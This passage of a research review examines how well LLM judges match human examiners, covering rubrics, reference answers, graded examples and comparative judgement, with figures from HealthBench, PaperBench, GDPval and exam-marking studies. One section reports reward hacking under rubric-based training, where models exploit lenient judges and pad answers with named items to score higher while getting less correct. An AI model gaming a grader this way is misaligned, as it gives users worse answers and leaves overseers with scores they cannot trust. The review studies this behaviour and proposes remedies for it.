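Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro did well by the usual standard. Across all 15 answers, their scores correlated with individual examiners' scores at 0.52 to 0.76, and the examiners' scores correlated with each other at 0.43 to 0.75.

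But a judge could look accurate on these three answers without reading them. If it gave each one a 5, it would miss the examiners' average by only about 0.2 points, whereas Examiners A, B and C missed it by 3.7, 1.6 and 2.1. A developer who chooses the judge closest to the average mark will therefore tend to pick one that avoids extremes, even where no examiner thinks a middling mark is right.

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro each noted in their comments on all three answers that Section 1023/1 was missing, but treated the omission as a moderate fault. If A is right about the law, they passed answers that should have failed. Adding more judges would not have revealed this, because 22 of the 26 judges averaged 5 or more on these answers and another three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A's view, and only on two of the three answers.

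Some judges also gave plausible marks for poor reasons. GPT-5.4 Mini's marks seem to agree with B and C, but its comments generally described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, and it gave high marks because the conclusion was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, yet its average on the three disputed answers was 4.8, almost the same as the examiners' 5.1.

The reference answer made the LLM judges more consistent with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro was 0.77 with all the material, 0.57 without the regulation and 0.47 without the reference answer. For the examiners, who had all the material, it was 0.36. These figures are rough because they come from only 15 answers, and the examiners' true alpha could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.71. The LLM judges' higher alpha also doesn't show that they were more accurate, since they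 agreed partly by leaning the same way on the disputed answers.

### Noise or a difference in values

Some people see low agreement among experts as noise, meaning that each piece of work has a true quality that experts perceive imperfectly. Others think experts legitimately value different things, so the same work can deserve more than one mark. An agreement rate alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

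Take the 70.8% agreement between experts in GDPval, and ignore ties. On the noise reading, one deliverable in each pair is truly better, and each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If the experts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their 70.8% agreement with each other implies that each is right 82% of the time. If the automated grader's errors are also independent, its 65.7% agreement with the experts implies that it is right 74% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with an expert only 82% of the time, since the expert would be wrong in the other cases. A judge that matched the experts' 70.8% agreement rate would make as many mistakes as a single expert. The majority verdict of three experts would be right 92% of the time, so it would be worth paying for more opinions.

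On the other reading, experts never make mistakes but have different priorities. Suppose that 82% of them always put accuracy first and the other 18% put presentation first, and that in every pair one deliverable is more accurate and the other looks better. Two randomly chosen experts will again agree 70.8% of the time. But in this case a larger panel would only confirm which group is bigger, and a judge's agreement rate would reflect how often it shares the majority's priorities. Real experts seem to weigh both qualities. In GDPval, GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and Claude Opus 4.1 on features such as formatting and slide layout.

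The most direct way to separate the two readings is to have experts grade the same work again after they have forgotten their first verdict. An expert would repeat that verdict 71% of the time in the pure noise example, no more often than a colleague would match it, and every time in the values example. Most real experts are presumably somewhere in between.

An expert who repeats a verdict may be repeating a mistake, so it also helps to have experts explain their verdicts to each other. If one points out a wrong calculation and the others change their marks, the disagreement came from an oversight. If they agree on the facts about the work and still give different marks, they more likely differ in their values or in how they interpret the rules.

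Random errors should be scattered across all the answers, while a difference in interpretation should appear wherever a particular issue comes up. The Thai examiners' disagreements fit the second pattern. Without the three disputed answers, their alpha rises from 0.36 to 0.73, and examiner A was strict on all three. The examiners also agreed that the conclusions were correct and differed only over how much the missing provision mattered.

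This is fairly good evidence of a difference in interpretation, but it depends on one examiner and one question. The researchers repeated the marking with three of the LLM judges but not with the examiners. The Bar Council could also issue a rule on missing provisions, which would make one of the two views an error.

The evidence from GDPval is more ambiguous. GDPval showed other experts the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's version. In about 23% of the new ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's version was better. In nearly half, the expert found it usable but weaker, and in about 29%, bad or catastrophic. Without repeated ratings from the same experts, we can't tell how many of the reversals were slips and how many were differences in taste. But experts who disagree about which of two reports is better may still agree that both are usable, which is often what a supervisor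 needs to know.

When experts hold different defensible views, averaging their marks discards information that a developer needs. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* recommends comparing an LLM judge with each view separately. On the disputed Thai answers, this comparison shows that almost every LLM judge's marks were far from examiner A's, which the average mark hides.

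## Rubrics in place of reference answers

The Thai examiners might have agreed if the marking regulation had stated how many marks to deduct for leaving out the decisive provision. Rubrics are meant to settle such questions in advance, and developers often use them with LLM judges when no reference answer is available. How well a rubric can replace a reference answer seems to depend mostly on whether the rubric's writer knew the answer.

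### How a rubric produces a score

The writer of a rubric lists criteria and gives each one a weight. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the usual score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and a total below zero counts as zero.

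*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which a 65 kg man has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full requirement as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A model could do the same calculation and still make the risky recommendation of giving the full 780 mEq in those four hours.

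| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | No |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | Half |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes |
| Interprets the blood values as severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | Yes |
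| Does not mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | Yes |

The positive weights add up to 22. If the judge marks the half-met criterion as unmet, the score is (5 + 3 + 2 − 1) / 22, or 41%. If the judge marks it as met, the score is 55%. Either way, the model gets a large share of the marks despite recommending about five times the intended dose.

This item-specific rubric gives the recommended dose, so a judge can mark the answer's dose as wrong without knowing anything about acidosis. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a generic rubric, with criteria such as whether the response is concise and contains correct information. A judge using that rubric would have to work out the safe dose itself.

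The wording of a single criterion can determine whether a judge can catch an error. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a test in which a model writes the rubrics from patient records and a reference answer. The model is told to write criteria like "The answer correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" and not "mentions the creatinine value", which wouldn't let the judge catch a wrong number.

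### Rubrics and human markers

Teachers and exam boards used rubrics long before AI developers did. In *The use of scoring rubrics*, Jonsson and Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies from education and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they are analytic and topic-specific and markers also get graded examples or training. An analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, whereas a holistic one gives a single overall mark. They did not find that a rubric by itself makes scores valid, meaning that the scores measure what they are supposed to, and markers who follow the same rubric may all reward the wrong thing.

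Vague rubrics may not even produce agreement among raters. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites Popham's 1997 warning that vague criteria can lead raters to interpret the same rubric differently or fall back on their overall impression. This fits the lower agreement in exam marking under levels-based mark schemes.

### Physicians and HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is among the largest tests that use a separate rubric for each item. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 checks whether a model's response meets each criterion.

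To check GPT-4.1 as a grader, OpenAI had physicians judge responses against a separate set of 34 "consensus" criteria. Each criterion applies to many conversations, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Usually two physicians judged each case, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

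In HealthBench, physicians judged that the response met the criterion about 77% of the time, so a grader that passed everything would agree with them equally often. HealthBench therefore scores graders by macro F1, on which that grader would get only 0.44. GPT-4.1 got 0.709, and agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

Newer graders also reach the physicians' level. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B had a macro F1 of 0.698 on the same verdicts, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. But when Gemma graded gpt-oss-120b on the full test, it gave a score 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader. On the hardest conversations, the gap was 11.6 points. *MeditronFO* attributes this to Gemma being more lenient on the criteria written for individual conversations. The physicians' verdicts cover only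 the consensus criteria, so they can't be used to tell which grader is right about the conversation-specific ones.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that little of the physicians' disagreement came from harsh or lenient individuals or from badly written criteria. The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion for less than 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Nearly all of that variation depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation left out relevant information or was ambiguously phrased, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, so better rubrics or fuller case notes would probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

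*GAPS* (2025), which generates rubrics from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted their criteria without explaining why. A grader that matched the physicians perfectly could still reproduce opinions that the medical evidence doesn't support.

### PaperBench and tests like it

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI test, measures how well AI agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree that splits the paper's contributions into smaller and smaller parts, down to criteria that an expert could each check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these criteria. The judge passes or fails each one, and the score for a larger part is the weighted average of the scores below it.

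Many of the criteria state a finding from the paper, for example that removing a component lowers a model's score. The judge also sees the paper and, for criteria about results, the output from running the agent's code. So even without a reference program, the judge has much of the information one would provide.

Starace and colleagues compared LLM judges with human experts, who need tens of hours to grade one attempt. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.73, o3-mini 0.83 and o1 0.84, while random verdicts scored 0.49. They chose o3-mini as their judge, which cost about $66 to grade each attempt.

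*Idea2Plan* (2025) later used a similar method to test judges on research plans, with yes/no questions for each of 30 papers. GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937. Two human annotators agreed on 88.4% of the verdicts, a kappa of 0.77. Every LLM judge wrongly passed criteria more often than it wrongly failed them.

Judges did less well in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests AI-written research reports against 2,593 criteria. Their agreement with human annotators, measured by macro F1, was 0.72 to 0.76 when they could only mark each criterion as pass or fail, and 0.53 to 0.57 when they could also give partial credit. The best human agreement was at least 12 points above the best judge's.

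Scores from these tests are not directly comparable because the answers, judges and annotators differ. The pattern still fits the idea that agreement depends on how concrete the criteria are. Checking whether a research plan includes a particular experiment requires less interpretation than deciding whether a doctor's advice is clear enough.

### Where the knowledge in a rubric comes from

An item-specific rubric can give a judge facts it lacks, but the rubric's writer needs a source for them. HealthBench relied on physicians, and PaperBench relied on paper authors. Gunjal and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, having models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. They showed the models a reference answer for each question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each.

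The researchers used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and the training made high-scoring answers more likely. In a separate experiment with 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, they varied the information the judge received.

| Basis for the judge's score in training | HealthBench score after training |
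|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from a reference | 35.9% |

Rubrics written from references did best, slightly ahead of the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics written without a reference scored about 4 points lower than those written with one, but still did as well as the reference answer itself. This seems to suggest that a model can make up for a missing reference by writing a good rubric.

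The rubric writer's superior knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the gain. When Gunjal and colleagues had Qwen-7B write the rubrics without references, the trained model still scored 31.9% on HealthBench, almost the same as with rubrics from much stronger models. A simpler explanation is that rubrics taught the model to cover more points, which HealthBench also rewards.

A multiple-choice test is a better check because mentioning more points doesn't raise the score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, training with item-specific rubrics raised accuracy by up to 7% (relative) compared with training with plain ratings. The gain over training with ratings based on a reference answer was small. Generic rubrics did worse than item-specific ones.

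A rubric written from a reference can also contain a lot that the reference doesn't. One reference in the science set is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric for that question has seven criteria, one of which is whether the answer explains "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers copied from the question. The model that wrote the rubric had to supply most of the content itself, and nobody may have checked that it was right. This is even more clearly true of rubrics built from references that a model wrote.

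Poor rubrics can make AI judges less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites an experiment in which rubrics that a model had generated naively reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%, worse than guessing. In another, on 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised the judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written criteria tended to focus on format and length and to miss requirements that the question left unstated, such as safety limits. A judge that follows such a rubric faithfully will be wrong for much the same reason as one that follows a wrong reference answer.

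### Taking the parts away one at a time

The most direct way to compare a rubric with a reference is to give a judge both and then remove one. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on writing tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Models had to fill gaps in a text, revise a draft, expand an outline, or write a whole piece from a short instruction. The references were mostly texts by professional writers. Thirty-six people with writing experience also scored the results, and *RAVEL* measured how often the judge and these people preferred the same text in a pair.

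| Material given to the judge | Fill gaps | Expand outline | Revise draft | Whole piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Everything except the list of traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| Everything except the rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| Everything except the reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference reduced accuracy the most on every task. On whole pieces, the judge with a rubric but no reference was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The samples seem to have been small, since every figure is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 pairs per task. With that many pairs, the margins of error would be 8 to 14 points either way, which is too wide to rank the rubric against the traits but not wide enough to explain a drop from 92% to 56%.

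Surprisingly, the reference mattered most for whole pieces, where the range of good answers is widest, so a professional's text can't have shown the judge the right answer. It may instead have shown how good a piece of this kind could be, as a graded example would. Or the judge's instructions, which the researchers developed with all the parts in place, may have worked badly once a part was missing. *RAVEL* doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

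*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues) found an even smaller benefit from rubrics when it tested judges on eight datasets without references. GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.414 with human scores when the instructions only asked it to rate quality, and 0.468 when they named the quality to rate, such as coherence. Adding a full definition and a description of each score level raised the correlation only to 0.469.

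Some smaller models gained more from the full rubric. Llama 3 8B improved from 0.294 to 0.352, though Phi-3 Medium got worse. The full rubric also helped more on two sets of stories, where the criteria included less standard qualities such as surprise. The likely reason for the result is that the rubrics were generic, and a capable model can already judge coherence without a definition. That reason still applies, although these judges are old now.

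Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, found clear benefits from item-specific rubrics. They made an altered version of each of a set of practitioner-approved answers and asked judges of different sizes to score both versions. Every judge picked out the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most. Rubrics written from reference answers helped more than rubrics written without them, which makes sense if an alteration changes a fact that the rubric states.

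The studies conflict less than they seem to. Rubrics help when they give the judge information it lacks, and a generic rubric adds little that a strong judge doesn't already have.

### Different judges, the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* suggests that giving several judges the same rubric is a poor way to catch one judge's errors, because the others often make the same ones. On rubrics for essays, dialogues and other texts, three LLM judges were compared with JEV, a judge that writes out no reasoning. On JEV's most confident errors, they gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For Perplexity's Decider, which also writes out no reasoning, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

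Using more expensive LLM judges, or having them reason for longer, made little difference to the overlap with JEV. On all seven tests with graded scales, the judges also agreed with each other more than with the human raters.

Some of these apparent errors may not be errors. Of JEV's 72 confident mistakes on items with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with each other on 62. But the judges also seem to lack information that the raters had. The clearest case is ELLIPSE, a set of essays by people learning English. Human raters gave one of the top two grades 36.3% of the time, but neither JEV nor any of the three LLM judges did so more than 4.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that the raters followed conventions about strictness that the rubric didn't mention.

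If so, adding judges can't help, because every judge reads the same incomplete rubric. This would fit Jonsson and Svingby's conclusion that human markers need examples or training as well as a rubric. The explanation is tentative, though, because the Decider read the same text and matched the ELLIPSE raters almost as often as the raters matched each other, and nobody has explained why.

### Training a model to satisfy the rubric

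A rubric that works for grading may stop working once developers train a model on its scores. The model only has to satisfy the judge on each criterion, and there are often easier ways to do that than giving a better answer.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished two ways this happens. In the first, the model exploits the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They had three frontier models check the criteria that each judge newly marked as met during training.

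With the weak judge, the share of these new passes that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, as a lenient judge might in the bicarbonate example.

The other problem is with the rubric, and a better judge doesn't remove it. After a model was trained with the strong judge in medicine, the frontier models preferred its answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

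The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than anticipating every way it could go wrong. HealthBench's criteria are less one-sided, at 76% and 23%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found an even larger decline and traced much of it to the weighted sum. Training on medical rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in text. An LLM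 judge, not a physician, produced all these scores, but two judges from different companies also preferred the untrained model's medical answers without seeing a rubric.

The researchers saw the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a specific item, such as a condition or drug, without discussing it raised the average score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than harmless rewording changed it.

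This casts doubt on the HealthBench gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, because the conversation-specific score that rose in that paper also rose in these experiments while the answers got worse. But this doesn't show that training on rubrics always fails. In the same experiments, both judges almost always preferred the trained model's answers on writing tasks and usually preferred them on dialogue, but they disagreed completely on science questions.

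One remedy is to stop easy criteria from making up for a missed essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. In the bicarbonate example, the criteria on calculation, dose and overcorrection could form one group worth 18 points, and those on describing the patient another worth 5. The model that recommended 780 mEq would get 5 out of 23, or 22%, instead of 41% or 55%.

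The researchers also gave each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Together, these changes raised the trained model's score on the consensus criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, without lowering its score on the others. That is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Simply making the answers 42% shorter had almost no effect.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduced the judge's role instead. They worked with questions about images, where many criteria have an exact answer, such as a number or a time. A language model extracts that value from the candidate's answer without seeing the correct value, which it might otherwise copy by mistake, and ordinary code compares the two. An answer that fails an essential criterion gets no credit. Wrong answers passed less often under this system, and the trained model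 did 0.8 to 1.7 points better across 15 tests than one trained only on whether its final answers were correct. But the code needs a correct value for the comparison, so these criteria work only where someone already has a reference answer.

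## Graded examples and comparisons as anchors

Rubrics often leave out how strict the marker should be, as the one for the ELLIPSE essays seems to have done. Exam boards therefore show markers real answers with the marks they deserve, and developers can likewise put graded examples in a judge's prompt. Another approach is to ask judges only which of two answers is better, without having them give marks.

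### What a graded example can fix

A judge's scores can be wrong in two ways. A severity error makes all the scores too low or too high by a similar amount. A ranking error puts the answers in the wrong order. The table shows five hypothetical answers scored by a judge who makes both kinds of error.

| Answer | Deserved mark | Judge's mark | Judge's mark plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 6 |
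| B | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The judge is 2 marks too strict on average. Suppose it reads a graded example much like answer C. It would have given the example a 4, but learns that the correct mark is 6. If it then raises all its marks by 2, they will be right on average, and its typical error will fall from 2 marks to 1.2.

But the order hasn't changed. The judge still puts A, the worst answer, above D, the second best, and the correlation between its marks and the deserved marks is still 0.59. With a pass mark of 6, it still gets two verdicts wrong. It used to wrongly fail C and D, and now it wrongly fails D and wrongly passes A.

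The correction also depends on which example the judge sees. An example like A would have led to no correction, because the judge marked A correctly. An example like D would have made it raise every mark by 4. Using several examples reduces the effect of any one of them. If the judge's errors on them are unrelated, the average correction from four examples is typically about half as far off as the correction from one.

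Graded examples can help markers more when they answer the same question that is being marked. On the Thai bar exam, an example that omitted the decisive provision and received a 1 would have shown every marker how to score that omission. A full-mark answer to the same question is practically a reference answer, while an example from another question mostly shows the general marking standard.

Some common statistics can't show whether a marker is too strict or too lenient. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* points out that strictness doesn't affect the correlation between a marker's scores and the agreed scores, whereas the rate of exact agreement reflects both strictness and how the marker ranks the work. An experiment that reports only correlations could therefore miss the main benefit of graded examples.

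### Exemplar scripts for human examiners

Jo-Anne Baird, Jackie Greatorex and John Bell published two experiments on examiner training in 2004. According to the abstract in AQA's *What makes marking reliable*, neither exemplar scripts nor discussion between examiners made marking more reliable. *Tools for the trade*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes how the experiments worked.

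In the first experiment, GCSE English examiners marked the same paper with a levels-based mark scheme. One group received no exemplars, another received scripts from the middle of each level, and a third received scripts that had only just reached each level. The exemplars came with the principal examiner's marks and reasons. On average, the three groups' marks were about equally far from the principal examiner's.

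However, the examiners who had seen mid-level scripts were stricter than the other two groups. This is compatible with equal accuracy, since marking 2 marks too strictly is as large an error as marking 2 marks too generously. These examiners may have treated a mid-level script as the minimum for its level and put weaker answers in the level below. If so, the exemplars changed the standard the examiners applied without making their marks more accurate.

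The second experiment tested whether discussion affected how well examiners agreed. GCSE history examiners marked some scripts, and then one group attended a meeting at which the principal examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme. A second group met and decided this by consensus, and a third had no meeting. When they marked another set of scripts, the groups did not differ significantly in how well their examiners agreed.

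Exemplars and meetings may still be useful despite these results. The history examiners had marked another paper in the same subject that summer, so they may already have shared a standard that one more meeting could hardly improve. The experiments also left out the monitoring that exam boards normally do. The examiners still valued the training. In a survey of 35 of them, the average usefulness rating was 6.25 out of 7 for both the mark scheme and the meeting, 5.40 for exemplar scripts and 5.17 for discussion with other examiners.

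Later experiments mostly compared ways of delivering the training, and few isolated the effect of exemplars. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* reviews several of them. Chamberlain and Taylor (2010) found that online and face-to-face training both helped history examiners a little, with no significant difference between the two, and suspected that the examiners were already too good to improve much. Knoch, Read and von Randow (2007) found that both online and face-to-face training brought markers of university writing closer together. But Knoch (2011) found that, over eight sittings of an English test for health professionals, feedback changed markers' severity and consistency no more than chance would.

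The clearest evidence in favor of exemplars comes from a study of which ones to use. Xi and Mollaun (2011) trained Indian markers to score the speaking section of an English test. Marking improved significantly in the group whose training included more recordings of people whose first language was an Indian language. Unlike in the GCSE experiment, the markers may have learned something new from these exemplars, such as how to interpret features of speech that they would otherwise have marked inconsistently.

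Older research also suggests that examples alone aren't enough. In a 2005 review, Meadows and Billington describe American rating scales with which examiners marked each script by matching it to sample scripts. Examiners using the scales agreed less than the designers had hoped. They also cite a 1984 study in which teachers agreed well on essays by students but disagreed sharply on essays by professional writers, who ignored parts of the task or showed far more knowledge than the teachers expected. Examples of ordinary student work might be similarly unhelpful for marking AI output, which can be both polished and badly wrong.

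### Choosing the better of two scripts

In comparative judgement, markers see two scripts and choose the better one. This avoids severity errors because markers never assign a mark. A statistical model then turns many such choices by different markers into a scale. The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people compare things more consistently than they rate them one at a time.

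The usual model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, gives each script a quality score. If script A has score a and script B has score b, then:

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

The odds that A wins are therefore eᵃ⁻ᵇ to 1. If markers prefer A to B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's score is about 1.1 higher than B's. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A against C, or a 90% chance, even if nobody has compared the two. When there are more scripts and some choices contradict each other, software finds the scores that make all the choices together most likely. Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis uses to rank models on professional tasks, use the same idea.

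A strict marker is equally strict with both scripts in a pair, so strictness cancels out. The general standard of the work also cancels out, because adding 5 to every quality score leaves all the probabilities the same. The choices therefore put the scripts in order but can't show whether they are all excellent or all wrong. Someone still has to decide where on the scale a pass begins, for instance by including a few scripts with agreed marks, which show what level the others have reached.

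Ofqual has tested whether comparison puts answers in a better order than marking does. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, by Holmes, Black and Morin, teams of 12 to 15 examiners judged 60 answers to each of three AS history questions, one from each of three exam boards. They chose the better answer from random pairs, and they also put all 60 in order with the help of six or seven anchor answers. The principal examiner had chosen the anchors to show different levels of quality and had discussed them with the examiners at a training day. Other teams of six to eight examiners had already marked the same answers with the ordinary mark schemes.

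The anchors didn't produce much agreement. The examiners' rankings correlated at 0.59 on average with the principal examiner's, compared with 0.57 for ordinary marking, and some pairs of examiners correlated at only about 0.15. However, most of the examiners who did the ranking had never marked that paper, while the markers were experienced, so the anchors and training may have made up for some inexperience.

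Holmes and colleagues also checked how well each method's combined results predicted the students' marks on the other part of the qualification. Those marks are a rough proxy for the true quality of the answers.

| Question set by | Marking | Ranking with anchors | Paired comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQA | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| OCR | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Pearson | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

No method was consistently better. Comparison might save time if a board wants more than one opinion on each answer. On the Pearson question, about 155 comparisons predicted the other marks as well as two markers did. Holmes and colleagues estimated that comparison would take 12.5 minutes per answer, against up to 30 for double marking. But they estimated the marking time from how long the ranking took. The model was also close to failing with so few comparisons, so a board would need more to be safe.

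### Is comparison special?

Studies of comparative judgement usually report a reliability of 0.8 or 0.9, far above the figures for essay marking. For the history questions it was 0.87 to 0.88, while two ordinary markers correlated at about 0.53. These two figures measure different things, because the 0.53 is the correlation between single marks, whereas each script's place on the comparison scale drew on 23 to 27 comparisons. Averaging the marks of 12 markers who correlate at 0.53 would give a reliability of about 0.93, by the Spearman–Brown formula.

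Benton and Gallacher made this argument in 2018 in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*. As Holmes and colleagues describe it, 17 markers had marked the same set of GCSE English essays. Benton and Gallacher used those marks to simulate comparisons, with the higher-marked essay winning each pair. The simulated choices predicted students' results on related tests at least as well as real comparisons of the same essays did. So the benefit seems to come from combining many people's opinions, and it doesn't much matter whether they compare essays or mark them. The real comparisons predicted about as well as double marking but took 23.5 minutes per essay instead of 14.

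In the same data, the principal examiner's mark predicted better than the average of two ordinary markers, but worse than the average of all 17. A senior examiner's mark, which most research on marking uses as the answer key, is therefore not necessarily the best available estimate of an essay's quality.

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested a simpler way to collect several opinions. Examiners chose a level for each of two criteria, but not a mark within the level. This took 3.1 minutes per essay, while the full mark scheme took 8.9. The table compares this method with others on sets of 150 GCSE English essays. Predictive value is the correlation with the student's mark on a similar essay in another exam.

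| Method | Hours to judge 1,000 essays | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme, one marker | 149 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only, three markers | 157 | 0.71 |
| Ranking packs of ten, each essay in three packs | 153 | 0.58 |
| Paired comparison, four per essay | 122 | 0.61 |
| Paired comparison, ten per essay | 304 | 0.71 |

Three quick opinions took about as long as one careful mark and predicted better. Paired comparison needed nearly twice as long to do as well. The ranking of the new methods is less certain, because each used different essays and their differences in predictive value weren't statistically significant. The figures also leave out training time. Still, levels-only marking has a practical advantage for oversight because it shows what standard an essay has reached.

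### When software chooses the pairs

Random pairing wastes effort, since comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals little. Adaptive comparative judgement instead uses earlier results to pair scripts that seem similar in quality. Its supporters have reported very high reliability. For example, *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported it for essays from an AS geography exam. Yet the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.63 with the ordinary marks. Errors in the ordinary marks must explain some of that gap, but Bramley argued in *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* (2015) that adaptive pairing itself inflates the reliability figure.

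For example, suppose four scripts are equally good and the markers choose between them at random. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. An adaptive system then pairs the winners (A with C) and the losers (B with D). Whatever the markers choose, the four results are consistent with a ranking. If A and B win their second comparisons, for instance, A is first and D is last.

Suppose the second round pairs each winner with a loser, so that A meets D and B meets C. If D and B win, the results form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. When choices are random, this happens a quarter of the time, so a circle is a sign of randomness. Adaptive pairing avoids the comparisons most likely to expose such contradictions, so luck can appear in the model's results as real differences in quality.

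*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that adaptive pairing can greatly increase a bias in the estimated scores, which raises the apparent reliability and may also change the order of the scripts. In response to Bramley's criticism, the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating an adaptive system. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes a modified algorithm that the method's developers also wrote in response. A developer who uses an LLM judge to compare answers and picks the pairs adaptively to save money could introduce the same bias. A simple precaution is to set aside some random pairs and check how well the estimated scores predict the judge's choices on them.

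### Graded examples in an LLM judge's prompt

Girrbach and colleagues found that LLM judges often make severity errors and that many rarely give low scores. Showing these judges an example of a low-scoring answer seems an obvious remedy.

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, tried this on questions of taste. They generated 626 images of food, clothing and buildings, half linked to the United States and half to mainland China, and paired each with a question answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated every image. Annotators within each group agreed well, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12. For example, many Americans see convenience-store food as low quality, while people in China tend to see it as fresh and reliable.

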